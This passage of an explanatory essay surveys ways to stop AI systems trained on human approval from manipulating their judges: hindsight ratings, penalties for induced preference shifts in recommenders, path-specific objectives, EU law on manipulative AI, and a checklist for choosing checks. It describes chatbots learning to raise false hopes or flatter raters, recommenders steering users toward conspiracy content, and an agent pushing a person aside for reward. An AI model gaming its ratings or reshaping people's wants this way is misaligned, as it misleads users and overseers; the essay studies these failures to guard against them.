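True utility was 0 for people who bought nothing and −1 for those who bought a product that didn't meet their requirement. For those who bought a suitable product, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price they paid. People who used the version trained on immediate judgments therefore did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have thought the two versions were about equally good.

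Training with hindsight also made the first rating, given before the outcome, more informative. This rating correlated positively with true utility among people who used that version, but not significantly among those who used the other version. The benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping. On tests for invented content, where higher scores are better, the version trained with hindsight averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the other version.

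The effects are large for such a simple change, but the experiment was a favourable case. The outcome was a plain fact about a product, participants saw replies that the researchers had generated in advance, and nobody spent their own money. A language model made the judgments used in training, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with human raters.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. That independence removes the reward for raising false hopes. It doesn't guarantee good advice, since a simulation in which every cheap laptop lasts ten years would still train the chatbot to recommend them.

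Judging in hindsight also can't protect someone whose wants have changed, as Bob's did, and optimizing over a longer horizon can even reward a system for changing those wants.

Shops that accept returns let customers judge goods after buying them. Elections offer similar hindsight, because voters can judge a government on its record. But voters see that record mixed up with everything else that happened in those years, and the government strongly influences how they interpret it.

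### Penalising changes in what people want

A developer who is worried about changed wants can try to make them unprofitable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, did this for a system that recommends content. They first trained a model on records of what users had chosen in the past, to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then scored each choice three times: by the user's preferences at that moment, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last of these stands in for how people would change "naturally", without a system steering them. Training maximised

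current score + initial score + natural score

With Bob's scores, showing conspiracy videos to the altered Bob earns 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 a step. Leaving the original Bob alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, so the service would never convert him. But the method still depends on Bob starting in a good state. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the records began, showing him conspiracy videos would earn 100 + 100 − 100 = 100 a step, while letting him lose interest would end up earning 10 − 100 + 10 = −80.

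In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement without the penalty scored 7.49 by users' current preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The total of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, though some improvement was to be expected because the second recommender was trained to maximise this total. Engagement fell by about 30%. A company that accepted this drop might lose advertising revenue to a rival that didn't, so firms may not adopt the penalty voluntarily.

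Those figures come from training in which the recommender learned directly from the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on its predictions of user behaviour. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on predicted behaviour instead, the penalty still worked nearly as well, and the predictions correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But they made the unpenalised system look much safer than it was, giving it a natural score of 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. A company that used such predictions to judge a single system could easily approve a harmful one.

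The users were simulated, and the researchers chose a setting where manipulation would be rewarded. The penalty also applies to good changes as well as harmful ones. It would discourage a system from introducing a reader to Jane Austen if neither the reader's initial tastes nor random recommendations would have led to her books. The penalty on agreement with false beliefs avoids this problem because it targets only that behavior.

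### Giving no credit for changed preferences

Penalizing a system for changing people gives it a reason to keep them as they are. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes making the system indifferent to such changes instead. The developer marks part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate", and the system receives no credit for reward it gains by changing that part.

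Let Z(a) be the state of the delicate part after the system takes action a, and let Z(0) be its state after some default action. Ordinary training favours the action that maximises R(a, Z(a)), the reward when all the action's effects are counted. The proposed objective is R(a, Z(0)), the reward calculated as if the delicate part had developed as it would after the default action.

The researchers illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is delicate, the agent has to calculate its reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever it does. It then has no reason to make the person fall in, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however,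 the agent takes the short path and has no reason to help them.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in a simulation of content recommendation. Users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method removes the reward for changing people but not the side effects, so it is safe only if those side effects are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be robust because people hear many competing views, but this applies less to someone who gets most of her political information from one chatbot.

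The main difficulty is that the developer needs a causal model of how the system's actions affect preferences and how preferences affect rewards. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effect the method requires, so the developer has to make further assumptions or estimate the effect in a simulation. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical question.

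That decision would be awkward for human ratings. If a developer treated a rater's beliefs as delicate, he would score an answer by the approval she would have given without reading its argument. The answer would get no credit for persuading her, whether it used invented statistics or a clear and correct proof. This might be acceptable for a chatbot that discusses elections, but it would be a poor way to train one that teaches geometry.

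Markets can partly remove the incentive to shape customers' judgments. A shop can pay its staff a salary instead of commission, which removes their reason to talk customers into buying things, although the owner still profits from every sale. Elections can hardly remove this incentive at all, because a party that gained nothing from winning votes would have no reason to respond to voters.

### Legal limits on persuasion

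European law treats misleading advertising, political advertising and manipulative AI quite differently. In advertising to consumers, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits claims that are false or likely to deceive the average consumer, if they are also likely to lead him to buy something he otherwise wouldn't. The claims don't have to cause him serious harm. A shop whose assistant invents a safety test to sell running shoes would probably break this rule. But the directive allows obvious exaggeration and doesn't stop advertisers from making a product glamorous, so it protects consumers' beliefs much better than their wants.

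The EU regulates political advertising through *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which has applied in full since October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The regulation restricts secrecy and targeting but not the content of advertisements. Each advertisement must carry or link to a notice with information about it, and publishers must keep these notices for seven years. Online advertisements also go into a public repository.

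Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if they collected the data from those people and obtained their explicit consent for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. A person who refuses consent must be able to use the service without political advertising. Parties that write to their own members and subscribers are an exception.

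The regulation makes a false claim about pensions easier for the other side to find and answer, though it does not prohibit the claim. In Ingham's terms, it helps competition work. The regulation does little about private conversations with a chatbot. A message from someone other than a political actor counts as political advertising only if it is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law. A political slant that a model picked up in training, without anyone designing it, would probably fall outside this definition.

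The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), prohibits some manipulation. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three other conditions also hold. The system must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision; it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in its guidance *Prohibited practices* that all the conditions must be met. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

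The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the law can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarizing the European Commission's guidelines, likewise says that no human needs to have intended the deception. This matters for models that learn from their ratings to mislead.

But the requirement of significant harm excludes most of the shaping discussed here. A single flattering reply about a quarrel rarely does that much harm. The guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to both reason and emotion as long as the system explains its objectives and how it works. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate practices in fields such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

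Proving a breach may be difficult too, because a regulator would need evidence that people took a decision they would not have taken otherwise. A randomised experiment could show that a chatbot raised sales of a product from 20 to 60 per hundred customers, but not which of the 60 would have chosen something else without the chatbot.

These laws restrict what firms or parties may do to people, but they don't regulate how much weight a company gives the approval it receives. A developer that trains on ratings from flattered users may therefore be acting lawfully.

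### A procedure for choosing a check

The choice depends on what the optimizer changed and on who can find out whether the judge was right.

1. **Identify what changed.** If people's reports changed but their beliefs and wants did not, look for a different signal. Meta's chatbot attracted hearts by saying goodbye, so a developer in that position could stop counting hearts on the last message of a conversation.

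2. **For a changed belief, look for a test.** If a computer, a laboratory or a public record can settle the question, use the result in place of approval. Make the test harder than the ones a hurried rater would try.

3. **If the judge will soon find out for herself, ask her afterwards.** This works for purchases and practical instructions, provided that she can tell what caused the result. It also helps to make returning the product or switching to another supplier cheap.

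4. **If only a careful expert can tell, check a random sample.** Keep the experts' verdicts out of the training, and compare their error count from one round to the next.

5. **If nobody can tell in time, find an opponent.** The opponent has to gain from disagreeing and be able to see what the optimizer told people. A rival party often meets both conditions, while a rival chatbot that also wants to please the user does not meet the first.

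6. **For a changed want, compare it with earlier ones.** Later satisfaction will not show whether the change was good. Record what people wanted before the system could influence them, ask what influence they would accept, and avoid rewarding the system for changes outside those limits. A penalty or a path-specific objective may help if the developer can predict preferences well enough, but neither has yet proved itself with real users.

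7. **If none of these is possible, narrow what the signal counts for.** A company shouldn't use a high rating for advice about a sister to train the chatbot's judgment of who was right.
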